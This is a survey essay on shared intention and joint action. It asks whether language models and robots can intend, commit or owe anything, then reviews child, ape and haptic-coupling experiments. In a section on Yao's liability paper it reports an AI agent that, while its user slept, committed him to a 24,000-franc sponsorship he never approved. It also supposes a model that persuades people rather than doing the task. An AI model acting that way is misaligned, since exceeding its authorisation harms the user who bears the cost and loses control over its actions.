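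A system could represent the board without intending to win, because the representation could be like the list kept by Anscombe's detective, which is supposed to match what happens and not to bring it about. For evidence about action, Goldstein and Levinstein turn to coding agents, language models that can use tools such as code editors and file systems. Given a large job, these agents break it into steps, often write out a plan and follow it, run tests, and try something else when a step fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes certain things about the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its current plan.

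Goldstein and Levinstein also give several reasons for caution:

1. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions.
2. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones.
3. The agent's tendencies are a patchwork from different stages of training and different sets of instructions, with no clear order of priority.
4. Small changes in wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its actions as means to a single end.

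Some of these matter less for joint action than for the general question of whether a model has a mind. People often get their goals from someone else, as Gilbert's Jake and Kirsten do from Isobel. People also don't need memories of last week to carry a table together, and *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a paper on legal liability, points out that some agents now do keep a memory across sessions. Instability is more serious, because a state that a chance change of wording can dislodge doesn't function as an intention. The patchwork of tendencies matters too, because it may cause that instability.

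Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess today has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. This would be enough for joint action if the agent remained stable until the job was done. The other reply is that the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. That would give the model a lasting desire but make it a strange partner. It would really intend to please the person, and might do that equally well by moving the table or by persuading the person that the table looked better where it was.

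Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have the right dispositions to act is still an open question. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They propose combining tests of behaviour with analysis of internal representations, and try this on a language model navigating a grid.

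### Leaning towards an outcome and settling on it

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for intentions in what researchers have found inside language models. The abstract of his preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, listed on PhilPeople, describes the result as mixed. He explains why in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, where he discusses five features of human intentions:

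1. they direct behaviour, whereas beliefs describe the world;
2. they can concern the next second or the next decade;
3. they can be very specific or quite abstract;
4. they commit the agent to one option;
5. they guide and constrain further planning.

Williams uses "commit" to mean that an intention settles a question for the agent who has it and tends to keep it settled. Such commitment is part of having an intention and does not involve owing a partner anything.

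He considers two kinds of internal state. The first comes from work by Eric Todd and colleagues on how models pick up a pattern from examples. A model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" tends to continue with "down". The researchers extracted an internal state that seemed to represent the task of finding opposites. When they inserted this state while the model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

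The second comes from researchers at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to continue as a rhyming couplet. An internal state for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote any of the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." That state influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it.

Williams thinks both kinds of state resemble intentions in several ways. They vary in how abstract they are and how far ahead they reach, and the rhyme is fairly strong evidence of planning. It is harder to say whether they direct behaviour, because much of a model's training only involves predicting text that someone else has written. A state that emerged from this training may have the function of describing text rather than producing it. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations help explain how a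 system achieves a particular outcome even when conditions vary. The state for finding opposites meets this standard fairly well, because it has much the same effect across many prompts.

The resemblance is weakest in commitment, because the model is likely to write "rabbit" but hasn't settled on it. At the end of the first line, states for other possible endings, such as "habit", are active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them seem to influence what follows. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a further step draws one. Williams says the same prompt might lead to "rabbit" seven times out of ten and to another word the rest of the time. By contrast, people who intend to spend their holiday in Denmark don't also intend to spend the same holiday in Thailand, even if they would like to do both.

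This is a good reason not to call the "rabbit" state an intention, but a written plan may be closer to one. Once the model has produced a word, that word stays in the text and affects everything after it. If a coding agent writes that it will fix the login page first, this rules out the alternatives for as long as the agent follows the plan. The competing rhymes could be the model's counterpart of deliberation, in which people also have several options in mind, and the written plan its counterpart of an intention. To count as an intention, the plan would have to keep guiding the agent despite distractions and tempting alternatives, which a study of a single rhyme can't test.

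Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, raise a more general doubt. Their subject is whether chatbots' sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't, because meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. Stone and Stojnić think the sentences are meaningful anyway, but they share the doubt about intentions. Part of their argument goes as follows:

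1. An agent that forms an intention restricts its later deliberation to options compatible with it, even if this means missing a better one.
2. Chatbots choose outputs that come close to maximising a reward, which reflects the kinds of response that human raters preferred.
3. It is not clear that choosing in this way commits a system to any specific outcome.

They extend the argument to agents and to models that reason step by step. In their view, the extra processing adds constraints, but the same reward still guides the choice.

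Suppose a robot helping to carry a table values getting it into the next room at 10, and halfway there it could do something else worth 10.5. A simple maximiser would put the table down, whereas a human partner wouldn't normally reconsider for so small a gain. But the robot's designers could subtract 2 for abandoning a task, so that the alternative was worth only 8.5 and the robot carried on. Maximising a reward is therefore compatible with sticking to a plan. Moreover, developers use the reward to train a model, and the finished model need not calculate it when it acts. If raters prefer systems that finish what they start, training could produce a system that does so. Stone and Stojnić claim little more than that training by reward doesn't guarantee intentions. Their argument shows this, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems have none.

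### Useful machines and social partners

Some philosophers object more to calling machines partners than to the idea that machines can pursue a goal with someone. In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) distinguish four grades of interaction, mainly by whether the human and the machine share a goal and whether people have anticipated everything the machine might do.

| Grade | Whose goal? | What can the machine do? | Example |
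|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Each has its own | Its objective may be fully or only partly predefined | A robot vacuum cleaner keeps its distance from people and cats |
| Collaboration | Shared, but set by the human | Only what people have anticipated and programmed | A care robot does the tasks its designers planned for |
| Cooperation | Shared, but set by the human | Things that nobody anticipated | A rover on an unknown planet finds its own routes |
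| Social partnership | Shared, and each has a real interest in it | Not what defines this grade | Two people act together |

(Their "coordination" is narrower than the requirement of that name, which a robot can meet whether or not it shares a goal with its partner.)

Schmidt and Loidolt discuss an imaginary solar-powered rover that keeps taking winding routes through the shade and warns scientists when they try to steer it into the sun. The scientists let it continue, and months later they discover unknown energy fields that would have drained it on the sunlit ground. Schmidt and Loidolt accept that such a machine would have helped people understand something new, but they still consider it a tool because it would not understand what it had found.

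Social partnership requires much more, according to Schmidt and Loidolt. They argue that a social partner must be something one can treat as an end in itself, Kant's term for something that matters for its own sake and not only for its usefulness. They think this depends on what the partner is, so a person can't make a machine into a partner just by feeling that it is one. Both partners must also be conscious and capable of empathy, which Schmidt and Loidolt understand as perceiving another's experience directly while having experiences oneself. A robot that infers from the air temperature and a person's face that the person is thirsty does not qualify. For similar reasons, they would speak of a machine's reliability, which one can measure, and reserve "trust" for beings that can have good or bad will.

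Schmidt and Loidolt also argue that most theories of joint action implicitly require consciousness. Bratman's is the exception, because plans and knowledge of plans can be described as information, and they think this is why roboticists prefer it. They suspect that a joint commitment without subjective experience would lack the "inner affirmation" of a human one and only imitate its outward signs. But this fits poorly with Gilbert's account. Marta and José have no inner affirmation of their walk to the bank, yet Gilbert counts them as committed because of what they openly expressed. Schmidt and Loidolt could reply that only a conscious being can express readiness for anything, but they would need to argue for that separately. They also waver about commitment, saying at one point that collaboration with machines involves no joint commitments and later that collaboration requires them.

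The appeal to ends in themselves faces a similar difficulty. Suppose two burglars are carrying a safe down a staircase, and each would happily abandon the other to the police. Each treats the other only as a means, yet they clearly intend to get the safe down together. Schmidt and Loidolt could reply that the burglars are still people whom one *could* treat as ends. But if the burglars can share an intention without treating each other as ends, it is hard to see why the mere possibility of doing so should matter to what they intend.

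Schmidt and Loidolt give good reasons to think that a machine without consciousness can't offer one valuable kind of relationship. Their position is not entirely clear, since they say that people can partner up with children and working animals but later reserve strict partnership for "human-like" agents. But shared intention doesn't seem to require such a relationship, so the argument does not show that a machine can't share an intention. They also say only that the technology for machines to be social partners is not yet in sight, not that machines could never be social partners.

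### Can a machine owe anything?

A machine might have stable intentions and still be unable to owe anyone its help. A partner's demands and complaints seem to make sense only when directed at someone who can answer for what they did. If nobody can hold a machine answerable, no machine can owe anything. Strasser and Wilby express a related intuition that it makes little sense to blame a computer morally for breaking down during an important task, and they add that people have no idea how to punish one.

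Gilbert holds that the obligations of a joint commitment are not moral ones, so her theory doesn't imply that only a moral agent can have obligations to a partner. A machine would have to be able to help create the commitment and to recognise a demand as a demand. It wouldn't have to be punishable, since Marta can rebuke José without being able to punish him.

Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, argue that commitments help people plan and coordinate, stabilise and perhaps strengthen their motivation to contribute, and make them more willing to rely on each other. They discuss five problems that roboticists could face in building robots able to take part in commitments, and propose solutions. Joint commitments raise a further difficulty because they involve a group. The person would have to identify with a group that included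 a robot, so meeting the conditions would depend partly on the human.

Designers could certainly build a robot that held on to the table until its partner agreed to stop, gave a warning when its battery was low and came back when someone shouted at it. It would behave much like the creatures in Gilbert's story, and would probably satisfy the customer who bought them. But this behaviour wouldn't show that the robot owed anyone anything, since a lock also stays shut until the right person opens it. To differ relevantly from a lock, the robot would have to hold on because its partner was entitled to its help, so it would need some grasp of what entitlement means. The benefits that Salice and Michael describe are a reason to build such a robot if possible, but they don't settle whether it is possible.

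Joint commitments bind both sides, so if a robot can't be a party to one, a person carrying a table with it isn't committed to the robot either. Someone who walks off and leaves the robot holding the table may annoy the robot's owner, but it would be odd to say that they had let the robot down. This suggests that neither is committed to the other, at least with robots like that one.

In a discussion of who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, Yao similarly argues that AI agents create only a "functional illusion" of meeting Bratman's conditions for acting together. Because agents adjust to feedback, divide a user's goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange, users trust them more and check them less. In one of Yao's cases, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World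 Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

The agent had made the agreement, but the organisers demanded the money from Heyneman. The law can also hold people responsible in such cases. Yao cites a Californian statute, AB 316, under which people who develop, modify or use an AI system can't defend themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously. Yao proposes that courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, much as they ask whether an employee who caused an accident was on the employer's business or running a personal errand.

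This shows where people currently direct their complaints, but not whether a machine could owe anything. Employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes, yet the employees still have obligations. Yao cites a single 2004 paper for the claim that AI systems lack normative commitments but doesn't argue for it, and the legal proposal would work without that claim.

The phrase "functional illusion" is also a little misleading. If intentions are whatever performs certain functions, as Bratman's account suggests, a system that performed all of them would not be creating an illusion. The Davos agent did not perform them all, because its plan for getting Heyneman into the event did not mesh with his, and it didn't check. Describing that failure doesn't require any claim about whether the agent had an inner life.

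### Joint action between unequal partners

Strasser and Wilby think that some interactions with machines fall between using a tool and cooperating with a person. They describe these as minimal joint actions, in which the machine has to meet different and less demanding conditions than the human partner. They build on accounts of young children's joint actions by Pacherie, Butterfill and others. Human partners are often unequal too. Strasser and Wilby observe that when a parent and child act together, the one who makes the fatal mistake is not necessarily the one who is morally responsible for it.

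They explain the inequality between humans and machines by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. Instrumental reasoning is finding suitable means to a fixed end, and reflective reasoning is choosing, evaluating and reconsidering ends. They recommend treating a machine partner as fully rational about means but completely unable to reason about ends, an attitude they call the "AI-stance". For example, the robot might choose the grip and the route, while the person decides where the table should go and whether it is worth moving.

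This division is less clear than it was. Strasser and Wilby argued that machines could not evaluate ends without artificial general intelligence, which they thought unlikely to arrive soon, if at all. Current agents already set and revise intermediate goals, though a person usually supplies the overall one. The Davos case also shows the risk of leaving the means entirely to the machine, which Strasser and Wilby say a person can sometimes do. Sponsorship was an effective way to get into the event, but Heyneman also wanted to avoid spending $31,000. A robot would make the same kind of mistake if it sawed off a table's legs to get it through a narrow door. To choose acceptable means, a machine needs a good deal of information about its partner's other ends, even if it never sets any ends itself.

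Strasser and Wilby would also divide moral responsibility within the limited domain where the machine acts. They suggest that a person who can't predict the machine, or can't react fast enough to stop it, might deserve a smaller share. It is less clear who should get the rest. They leave to future research whether liability insurance could help machines meet their responsibilities. Insurance would ensure that someone paid for a broken table, but it would not mean that the machine had owed the person any help in carrying it.

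Strasser and Wilby also acknowledge a difficulty about intention. Bratman holds that in a truly cooperative activity both partners intend the end, so a cook who helps to make hollandaise sauce at gunpoint is not really cooperating. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can intend an end, and conclude that acting with one is a different type of social interaction. If they are right, a person and a robot could perform a joint action in which only the person intended that they act together. The robot might not meet even Butterfill's minimal conditions, which require each partner to want the outcome to result from what both of them do. Bratman's conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so a person and a machine might have some other kind of shared intention. But Strasser and Wilby propose an unequal form of joint action, and anyone who argued for such a shared intention would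 still have to explain what the two partners' intentions had in common.

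## Studies of joint attention and cooperation in children and apes

A two-year-old can hold one side of a small trampoline and help an adult bounce a block on it, but usually can't yet tell you that someone has a false belief about where the block is. Tomasello and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and Sharing Intentions*, date the beginnings of understanding intentions to around a child's first birthday, and of understanding beliefs to around the age of four. (Experiments that measure where infants look suggest that they keep track of beliefs much earlier in some form, and psychologists disagree about what form.)

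If children act with a partner years before they can reason about what the partner thinks they believe, shared intention may require less than Bratman's conditions, which include intentions about the other person's intentions. Alternatively, young children may act together without sharing intentions. Either possibility would matter for machines, because a machine might also act with a person while understanding very little about that person's mind.

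### Following a gaze and attending together

Research on joint attention began with studies of where babies look. In *The capacity for joint visual attention in the infant*, Scaife and Bruner (1975) investigated to what extent infants follow an adult's shift of gaze during their first year. They tested infants from the age of two months, and the younger ones rarely followed, according to a later review, *The Origins of Gaze-Following*. Researchers have since disagreed about when gaze-following appears, partly because they have tested it in different ways. Tang and colleagues (2023) tested the same 43 infants every month from 4 to 12 months, using gaze, pointing and both together. In *The slow emergence of gaze- and point-following*, they report that infants didn't follow reliably until after six months, and then improved slowly up to their first birthday.

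Infants also seem to learn during this period to take account of whether an adult's eyes are open. Nine-month-olds follow a turning head about as often when the adult's eyes are shut as when they are open, but 10- and 11-month-olds follow more often when the eyes are open.

Joint attention takes more than following someone's gaze, because both individuals have to be aware that they are attending to something together. Chimpanzees follow gazes very well. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) describe how a chimpanzee that looks where someone else is looking and finds nothing interesting will check back with that individual. Chimpanzees also go after contested food only if a dominant animal can't see it. A chimpanzee that does this knows what the dominant animal sees, but the dominant animal may have no idea that it is being watched.

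In a doctoral thesis supervised by Carpenter and Tomasello, Siposova distinguishes four levels of social attention: monitoring, common, mutual and shared attention. Suppose you and I are about to lift a table with a loose leg. If I see you looking at the leg and you don't know that I have seen you, I am only monitoring your attention. If each of us notices that the other has seen the leg, our attention is common. It becomes mutual when we are also attending to each other, and shared when we communicate about the leg, perhaps just by exchanging a worried look. After that look, neither of us could easily claim not to have known about the leg, so the higher levels have some bearing on what partners can expect of each other.

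Infants may not need to follow their parents' gaze to look at the same things. Chen Yu and Linda Smith fitted one-year-olds and their parents with head-mounted eye trackers and filmed them playing with toys at a table. In *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* (2013), they report that the infants seldom looked at their parents' faces, but that infant and parent still often looked at the same toy at the same time. The infants did this largely by watching hands, which works because people tend to look at what they are handling. In another experiment, infants of 8 and 12 months and adults watched videos of someone performing simple actions for a baby, and all three groups looked more at the hands and objects than at the face.

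This is encouraging for builders of robots that carry things, because hands are easier to track than eyes. But these experiments measured only whether two people looked at the same thing together, not whether either was aware that they were doing so. A robot that tracked hands equally well could therefore still be at the level of monitoring.

### When the partner stops

Psychologists can test whether a child playing a game with an adult shares a goal with the adult, or is just doing something enjoyable nearby, by having the adult stop playing. A child who cares only about their own actions should carry on or lose interest, while a child with a joint goal should try to get the adult to start again.

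Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tried this with sixteen 18-month-olds and sixteen 24-month-olds. Each task needed two people:

1. In the elevator task, one person pushed a cylinder up from below and held it there while the other took a toy out of it. Transparent screens prevented anyone from doing both.
2. In the tube task, two people pulled the handles at either end of a long tube to open it and get a toy.
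3. In the double-tube game, one person sent a block down one of two sloping tubes and the other caught it in a tin can.
4. In the trampoline game, two people held opposite sides of the trampoline to make a block bounce.

The child watched two adults do the task, then did it with one of them. In later trials the adult stopped for 15 seconds, for example by dropping his handle or holding on to the block. During this pause he looked at the child but did not respond.

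The researchers gave versions of the same tasks to three young chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, two aged 51 months and one aged 33 months. Humans had raised all three, and their partner was a caretaker they saw every day. The prize was food, because toys had not motivated them. The table below shows what the children and chimpanzees mainly did during an interruption, as an average percentage of each participant's interruptions.

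| Main behaviour | 18 months | 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, or played with the apparatus in some other way | 23 | 17 | 33 |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29 | 22 | 54 |
| Waited, ready to continue | 26 | 22 | 13 |
| Tried to bring the partner back | 22 | 38 | 0 |

The difference between the two ages in the last row wasn't statistically significant. On average, children communicated in over half of the interruptions, because they often did so briefly even when they spent most of the 15 seconds on something else. All 32 gestured to the adult at least once. Some pointed at the opening of the elevator while looking at him, some pushed the tube towards him so he could take his handle, and the older ones often spoke ("Lift it").

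The 18-month-olds were not very good at the tasks. When they had to send the block down whichever tube the adult was waiting at, they chose the right tube no more often than chance, and 5 of the 14 who played this role never changed tubes. But they gestured to the adult about as often as the 24-month-olds, who coordinated much better. By contrast, the robot arm that keeps a table level would follow its partner's movements precisely but do nothing to bring the partner back.

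The chimpanzees could coordinate to get food. Two of them reliably lifted a door so that the caretaker could reach the food behind it. But Warneken and colleagues point out that the chimpanzees sometimes seemed to lift it just for fun, and that the caretaker then timed her reach to match. In those cases only the human adjusted, as she would with a robot that replays a recorded path.

None of the chimpanzees made any detectable attempt to communicate during the 22 interruptions. The same three had shown in other studies that they could, by handing people objects or taking a person's hand when they couldn't open a container. But the researchers could not reliably tell where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed appeals made with the eyes.

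Three chimpanzees are too few to show what the species can't do. They also had a partner from another species and worked for food, while the children had a human partner and worked for toys. None of the three wanted to play the trampoline game, which may mean that chimpanzees don't form joint goals in play or that these three weren't interested in trampolines.

### A partner or a social tool?

The children may have behaved this way without sharing an intention with the adult. A child who wanted the toy needed someone to push up the cylinder, and may have tried to get the adult to start again only for that reason. Warneken and colleagues call this treating the partner as a "social tool", and admit that their experiment can't fully rule it out. They also report that 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put the toy back after getting it out, apparently to start again. This suggests that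 the children wanted the activity as well as the toy, but a child can enjoy an activity that involves another person without thinking of it as something they are doing together.

Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, tested this explanation in two experiments, with 24 children aged 27 months and another 24 aged 21 months. In two of the games, the child needed the adult's help, as before. In the other two, each player had their own equipment, such as a toy train to roll down a ramp, so the child could carry on alone. Sometimes the adult stopped because she was unable to continue, for example after accidentally knocking her train onto the floor. At other times she was unwilling, and deliberately put the train on the floor while saying "Well, no".

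Children encouraged the adult about equally often whether or not they needed her. The 27-month-olds encouraged her by gesture in 25% of interruptions when they needed her and 27% when they didn't, and the younger children did so in 25% and 26%. If she was only a tool to them, they should have encouraged her more when they needed her. Both age groups encouraged her more when she was unable to continue than when she was unwilling, the older children in 33% and 19% of interruptions and the younger ones in 32% and 17%. Six of the older children protested at least once, always when she was unwilling.

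These results count against the simplest version of the tool explanation, in which children respond only to losing the adult's help. They are weaker evidence of a joint goal. In the paper's main test, the effect of the adult's reason was significant in the younger group only because the researchers tested for a difference solely in the direction they had predicted. Toddlers also help adults who drop things when no one is playing together, so these children may have picked up the train just because someone had dropped it. A child could also want the adult's train to roll down the ramp because two trains are more fun to watch than one.

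The two papers also differ on what a joint goal would lead a child to do. The 2006 paper reasons that a joint goal involves a commitment, so a child whose partner abandons it should try to win the partner back. On that reasoning, the unwilling adult should have received many appeals. The 2012 paper predicts fewer appeals to her, because she has given up the joint goal while the clumsy adult presumably still has it. Both predictions are sensible, but if a child can show a joint goal either by pursuing a partner who quits or by leaving her alone, the number of appeals is weak evidence by itself. The children's protests are better evidence, because Gilbert would expect protest from someone whose partner had no right to stop. But protests were rare, and only one of the younger children protested.

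### Leaving a joint game

Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello looked for commitment more directly in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009). In their first study, an adult either proposed a game and waited for the child to agree, or joined in with what the child was already doing. Later the adult stopped playing. Three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her, more often if they had agreed to play together. Two-year-olds tended to encourage her either way.

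In the second study, someone offered three- and four-year-olds a more attractive game while they were playing with an adult. Children who had agreed to play with the adult were more likely than those who had not to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at her or handing her the toy.

Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, describe experiments by Hamann and colleagues. Three-year-olds helped a partner get a reward more often if the two had been working together, and they shared the rewards equally more often after working together than after working side by side. Two-year-olds showed neither difference. When three-year-olds in one experiment accidentally got their own reward early, they tended to keep going until their partner had one too, whereas chimpanzees in a similar situation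 did not stay committed once they had theirs.

The signs of commitment appear about a year after the appeals to an absent partner, and they depend on a prior agreement, as Gilbert's theory predicts. They don't show that three-year-olds understand that neither party can cancel the agreement alone. A child who hands over a toy before leaving may have learned that this is polite, just as parents teach children to say goodbye. But to explain the results, these manners would have to be fairly subtle, because the children applied them more often to people with whom they had an agreement.

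In the interruption test, two-year-olds try to bring a partner back whether or not the partner had agreed to anything beforehand, so trying to bring a partner back is not evidence that the child thinks the partner owes them something.

### Tomasello's thesis and the other apes

Research was showing that apes understood more about what others see and intend than researchers had thought, yet apes did not build institutions or teach their young as humans do. In 2005, Tomasello and colleagues argued that something besides understanding other minds had to explain the difference. They proposed that only humans are biologically adapted for taking part in activities with shared goals and coordinated plans, an ability they called shared intentionality.

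In the current version of Tomasello's account, *Shared Intentionality* (2025), two individuals form a joint agency if each has the goal that they act together and both know together, or "in common ground", that they share this goal. This resembles the common knowledge in Bratman's conditions. The partners coordinate their roles and attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal. Because either may be tempted to drop out, they may begin with a joint commitment, which entitles each to rebuke the other. Tomasello thinks that humans evolved these abilities when they came to depend on one another for survival, and that cultural groups later extended them to strangers through conventions, norms and institutions.

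The claim that only humans do this has drawn much criticism. Tomasello acknowledges that other researchers argue that great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans, may also form joint agencies and make joint commitments. Warneken and colleagues cite studies in which chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas tried to re-engage a partner who had stopped taking part in a joint activity. The bonobos were playing social games with humans, the kind of activity that the Leipzig chimpanzees ignored.

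In an older experiment described in the 2006 paper, a chimpanzee needed a partner to pull one of two handles, and sometimes took the partner by the arm and led her to the apparatus. The paper discounts this on the grounds that the chimpanzee used physical effort and didn't communicate. That seems unfair, because the same researchers counted it as communication when a child pushed the adult towards the apparatus. A better reason for caution is that the chimpanzee did this only after a lot of practice, whereas the children did it in tasks they had just learned.

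Bringing back a partner should count equally as evidence of a joint goal in toddlers and bonobos, so anyone who thinks the bonobos were only using the humans as tools should take that explanation seriously for toddlers too. Warneken and colleagues accept this, and it was one of their reasons for running the 2012 experiments. The case for human uniqueness therefore now depends less on the interruption test than on evidence about commitment, such as the finding that chimpanzees stopped helping once they had their own reward.

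Tomasello also replies that if apes really do all these things, it is unclear why they haven't produced cultures like ours. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that shared intentionality is *sufficient* for human culture. But it doesn't show that apes have no joint goals, because they could have them and still lack something else that culture needs, such as language or a talent for copying exactly what others do.

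The thesis matters for machines mainly as a warning. In apes, skill at working out what others see and want apparently does not bring a full human interest in doing things together, and there is no obvious reason why it should in a robot.

### Butterfill's objection

Many of these psychologists believe that acting together helps children learn about minds. Moll and Tomasello (2007) provide some support with an experiment in which infants had to work out which objects an adult had already experienced. Infants of 14 and 18 months could do this if they had played with the objects together with the adult. Only the 18-month-olds could do it if they had watched her handle the objects alone, and neither group could if she had watched from a distance while they played. So infants seem to first understand what other people know by doing things with them. This makes it plausible, though it doesn't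 prove, that acting together causes their later understanding of minds.

Several of the same psychologists also use Bratman's account to say what joint action is. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, argues that they can't have it both ways. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. acting together helps children come to understand minds;
2. people who act together always share an intention;
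3. shared intentions serve, among other things, to fit the partners' plans together.

Coordinating plans generally requires thinking about other people's intentions as parts of their plans. So if the second and third claims are true, children need a sophisticated understanding of minds before they can act together, and acting together can't explain how they acquire it.

The objection doesn't depend on the age at which children begin to understand intentions. Even if they did so at six months, joint action couldn't explain an ability that it already required. Bratman's conditions are only sufficient, so children might share intentions in some simpler way, but that possibility alone doesn't answer the objection. Butterfill grants that people can sometimes coordinate their plans without thinking about each other's intentions. For example, colleagues who always have lunch at the same place and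 time only need to settle on a day. But this works because they have an established routine, which a toddler meeting a stranger with an unfamiliar apparatus lacks.

Butterfill rejects the second claim. He thinks small children's joint actions involve shared goals, in the minimal sense described earlier, and that a child can expect someone's action to be directed to an outcome without understanding what a plan is. Adults also act together in this way when they lift a two-handled basket, since each person usually just takes a handle without planning it.

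Malinda Carpenter defends the use of Bratman's account. Carpenter (2009) lists what joint action requires, including an ability to help and an understanding of goals, intentions, common knowledge and commitments. She maintains that one-year-olds understand "quite a bit about others' goals and intentions". In lecture slides that mention Butterfill's objection, Carpenter (2016) says that one-year-olds have at least most of these prerequisites. If so, they might share intentions, but their understanding of minds would then need another explanation.

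The weakest item on the list is commitment, since two-year-olds in the leave-taking research didn't yet distinguish partners who had agreed to play from those who hadn't. Butterfill's lecture *Origins of Mind* presses a different point, that Carpenter runs together goals and intentions. Bratman's intentions are parts of plans, so children who share them should be able to plan with a partner in mind. Several experiments suggest that this comes late:

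- Warneken and colleagues (2014) gave pairs of children a task that needed two different tools. One child had to choose the tool that the other lacked. Three-year-olds generally failed to plan ahead for this, while five-year-olds were quite good at it.
- Paulus and colleagues (2016) asked people to pass a tool in such a way that the other person could use it easily. Three- and five-year-olds didn't take the other person into account, although they planned well when working alone. Seven-year-olds learned to, and adults did it from the start.
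- Gerson and colleagues (2016) had three-year-olds put coloured balls into matching egg cups, where one two-coloured ball had to go in the right place to leave room for the rest. The children did better than chance when they played alone or took turns with a machine. When they took turns with a puppet as their partner, they did no better than chance.

The turn-taking was much the same with the puppet as with the machine, so planning seems to have become harder once the children had to think of the plan as belonging to two agents.

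These tasks also demand memory and self-control, so a child who fails them may still understand intentions. In a further experiment, children passed cups to an adult who had only one hand free, and even the youngest showed some sign of making a considerate first choice. But Carpenter's position requires toddlers to use what they know about a partner's intentions when they act together, and there is little evidence that they do. One could also argue that children learn about minds from some simpler kind of interaction, not from joint action. Butterfill allows for this, but observes that those who insist that all joint action involves shared intention don't argue for it.

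Machines don't have to learn about minds in the order that children do. Designers can give a robot a model of its partner's plans before the two have done anything together, and a language model learns a great deal about beliefs and intentions from text. So Butterfill's objection does not show that machines cannot share intentions of Bratman's kind, though Butterfill's less demanding alternative still applies to them.

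### Could a machine pass the interruption test?

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table, and the person puts down their end and folds their arms for 15 seconds. The robot stops, points at the person's end and plays a recording saying "Please lift". By the standards of the 2006 experiment, the robot has tried to get its partner to rejoin the task. But its designers could have produced this behaviour with a single rule that makes the robot point and play the recording whenever the person's end stops moving. A robot following this rule would do the same after the table reached the right room, because the rule doesn't include the table's destination.

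The test measures whether someone notices that a partner has stopped, treats the partner's contribution as needed or wanted, and has some way of asking for it. It is reasonable to read more than this into a child's behaviour because nobody had prepared the child for the experimenter to stop. The 2012 experiments are more persuasive for a similar reason: children responded differently depending on whether the adult was unable or unwilling to continue, even though the adult showed this in quite different ways across the four games. A designer who had read the paper could program a machine with a rule for each game. A system trained on recordings of people working together might also have learned to call people back in the right tone of voice.

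An experimenter could make the test harder for machines by changing what the goal requires. If the person stops because their end of the table is stuck on a carpet, calling them back won't help, and the robot should lower its own end and help free theirs. If they stop because they realise the table belongs upstairs, the robot should change its route. A system that handled many such cases without preparation would very probably represent the outcome both partners were working towards. But it might still treat the person as a means to that outcome, in which case its goal would not be a joint one.

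The 2012 experiments addressed this by including games the child could play without the adult. A similar test for a robot would use a table light enough for it to carry alone. If the person stopped, a robot whose only goal was to move the table would keep going, while one whose goal was to move it together would try to get the person to rejoin, as children often do. But someone who stops helping partway through a house move would probably be glad if the robot finished the job, so designers have little reason to build one that would pass this test.

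## Experiments with pairs of people joined by force

Adults carrying a table together seldom have to remind each other to keep going, because each can feel through the table what the other is doing. To find out how much people learn this way, experimenters usually replace the table with two handles linked by a computer.

### The linked handles

Two people sit at separate screens, and each holds a handle attached to a motor. A computer tracks both handles and drives the motors so that each hand feels a pull towards the other, as if an elastic band joined them. Each person sees a moving target and a cursor for their own hand, but not the partner's cursor. In most versions a curtain separates the two, and they are not allowed to speak.

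The pull grows with the distance between the hands. At a common setting of 120 newtons per metre, it is zero when the hands are in the same position and 6 newtons, about the weight of 600 grams, when they are 5 cm apart. People notice a pull of this size, but it is too weak to do the task for someone who relaxes and lets the partner lead.

The set-up isolates the haptic channel because one person can learn from the other's movements only through the handle. The curtain matters because seeing a partner can change how people use force. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) had pairs pass a force back and forth as accurately as they could, and found that facing the partner influenced these exchanges.

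Unlike a table, the motors also let experimenters switch the band off between trials to compare the same people linked and alone, make the band stiffer or softer, or replay an earlier participant's movements. Evidence of communication has to come from the forces and from whether people do better linked than alone. Similar movements are not evidence here, since both people usually follow the same target and would move alike anyway.

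### Pushing against each other

In *Haptically Linked Dyads*, Reed, Peshkin and colleagues (2006) used a simpler device, a rigid crank with a handle at each end. Thirty students worked it in pairs, with a curtain between them. A projector showed a target on a disk attached to the crank, and they had to turn the crank until a mark reached the target, then hold it there until the next target appeared. Each student also did the task alone. Because two people can push harder than one, the researchers doubled the crank's inertia for pairs.

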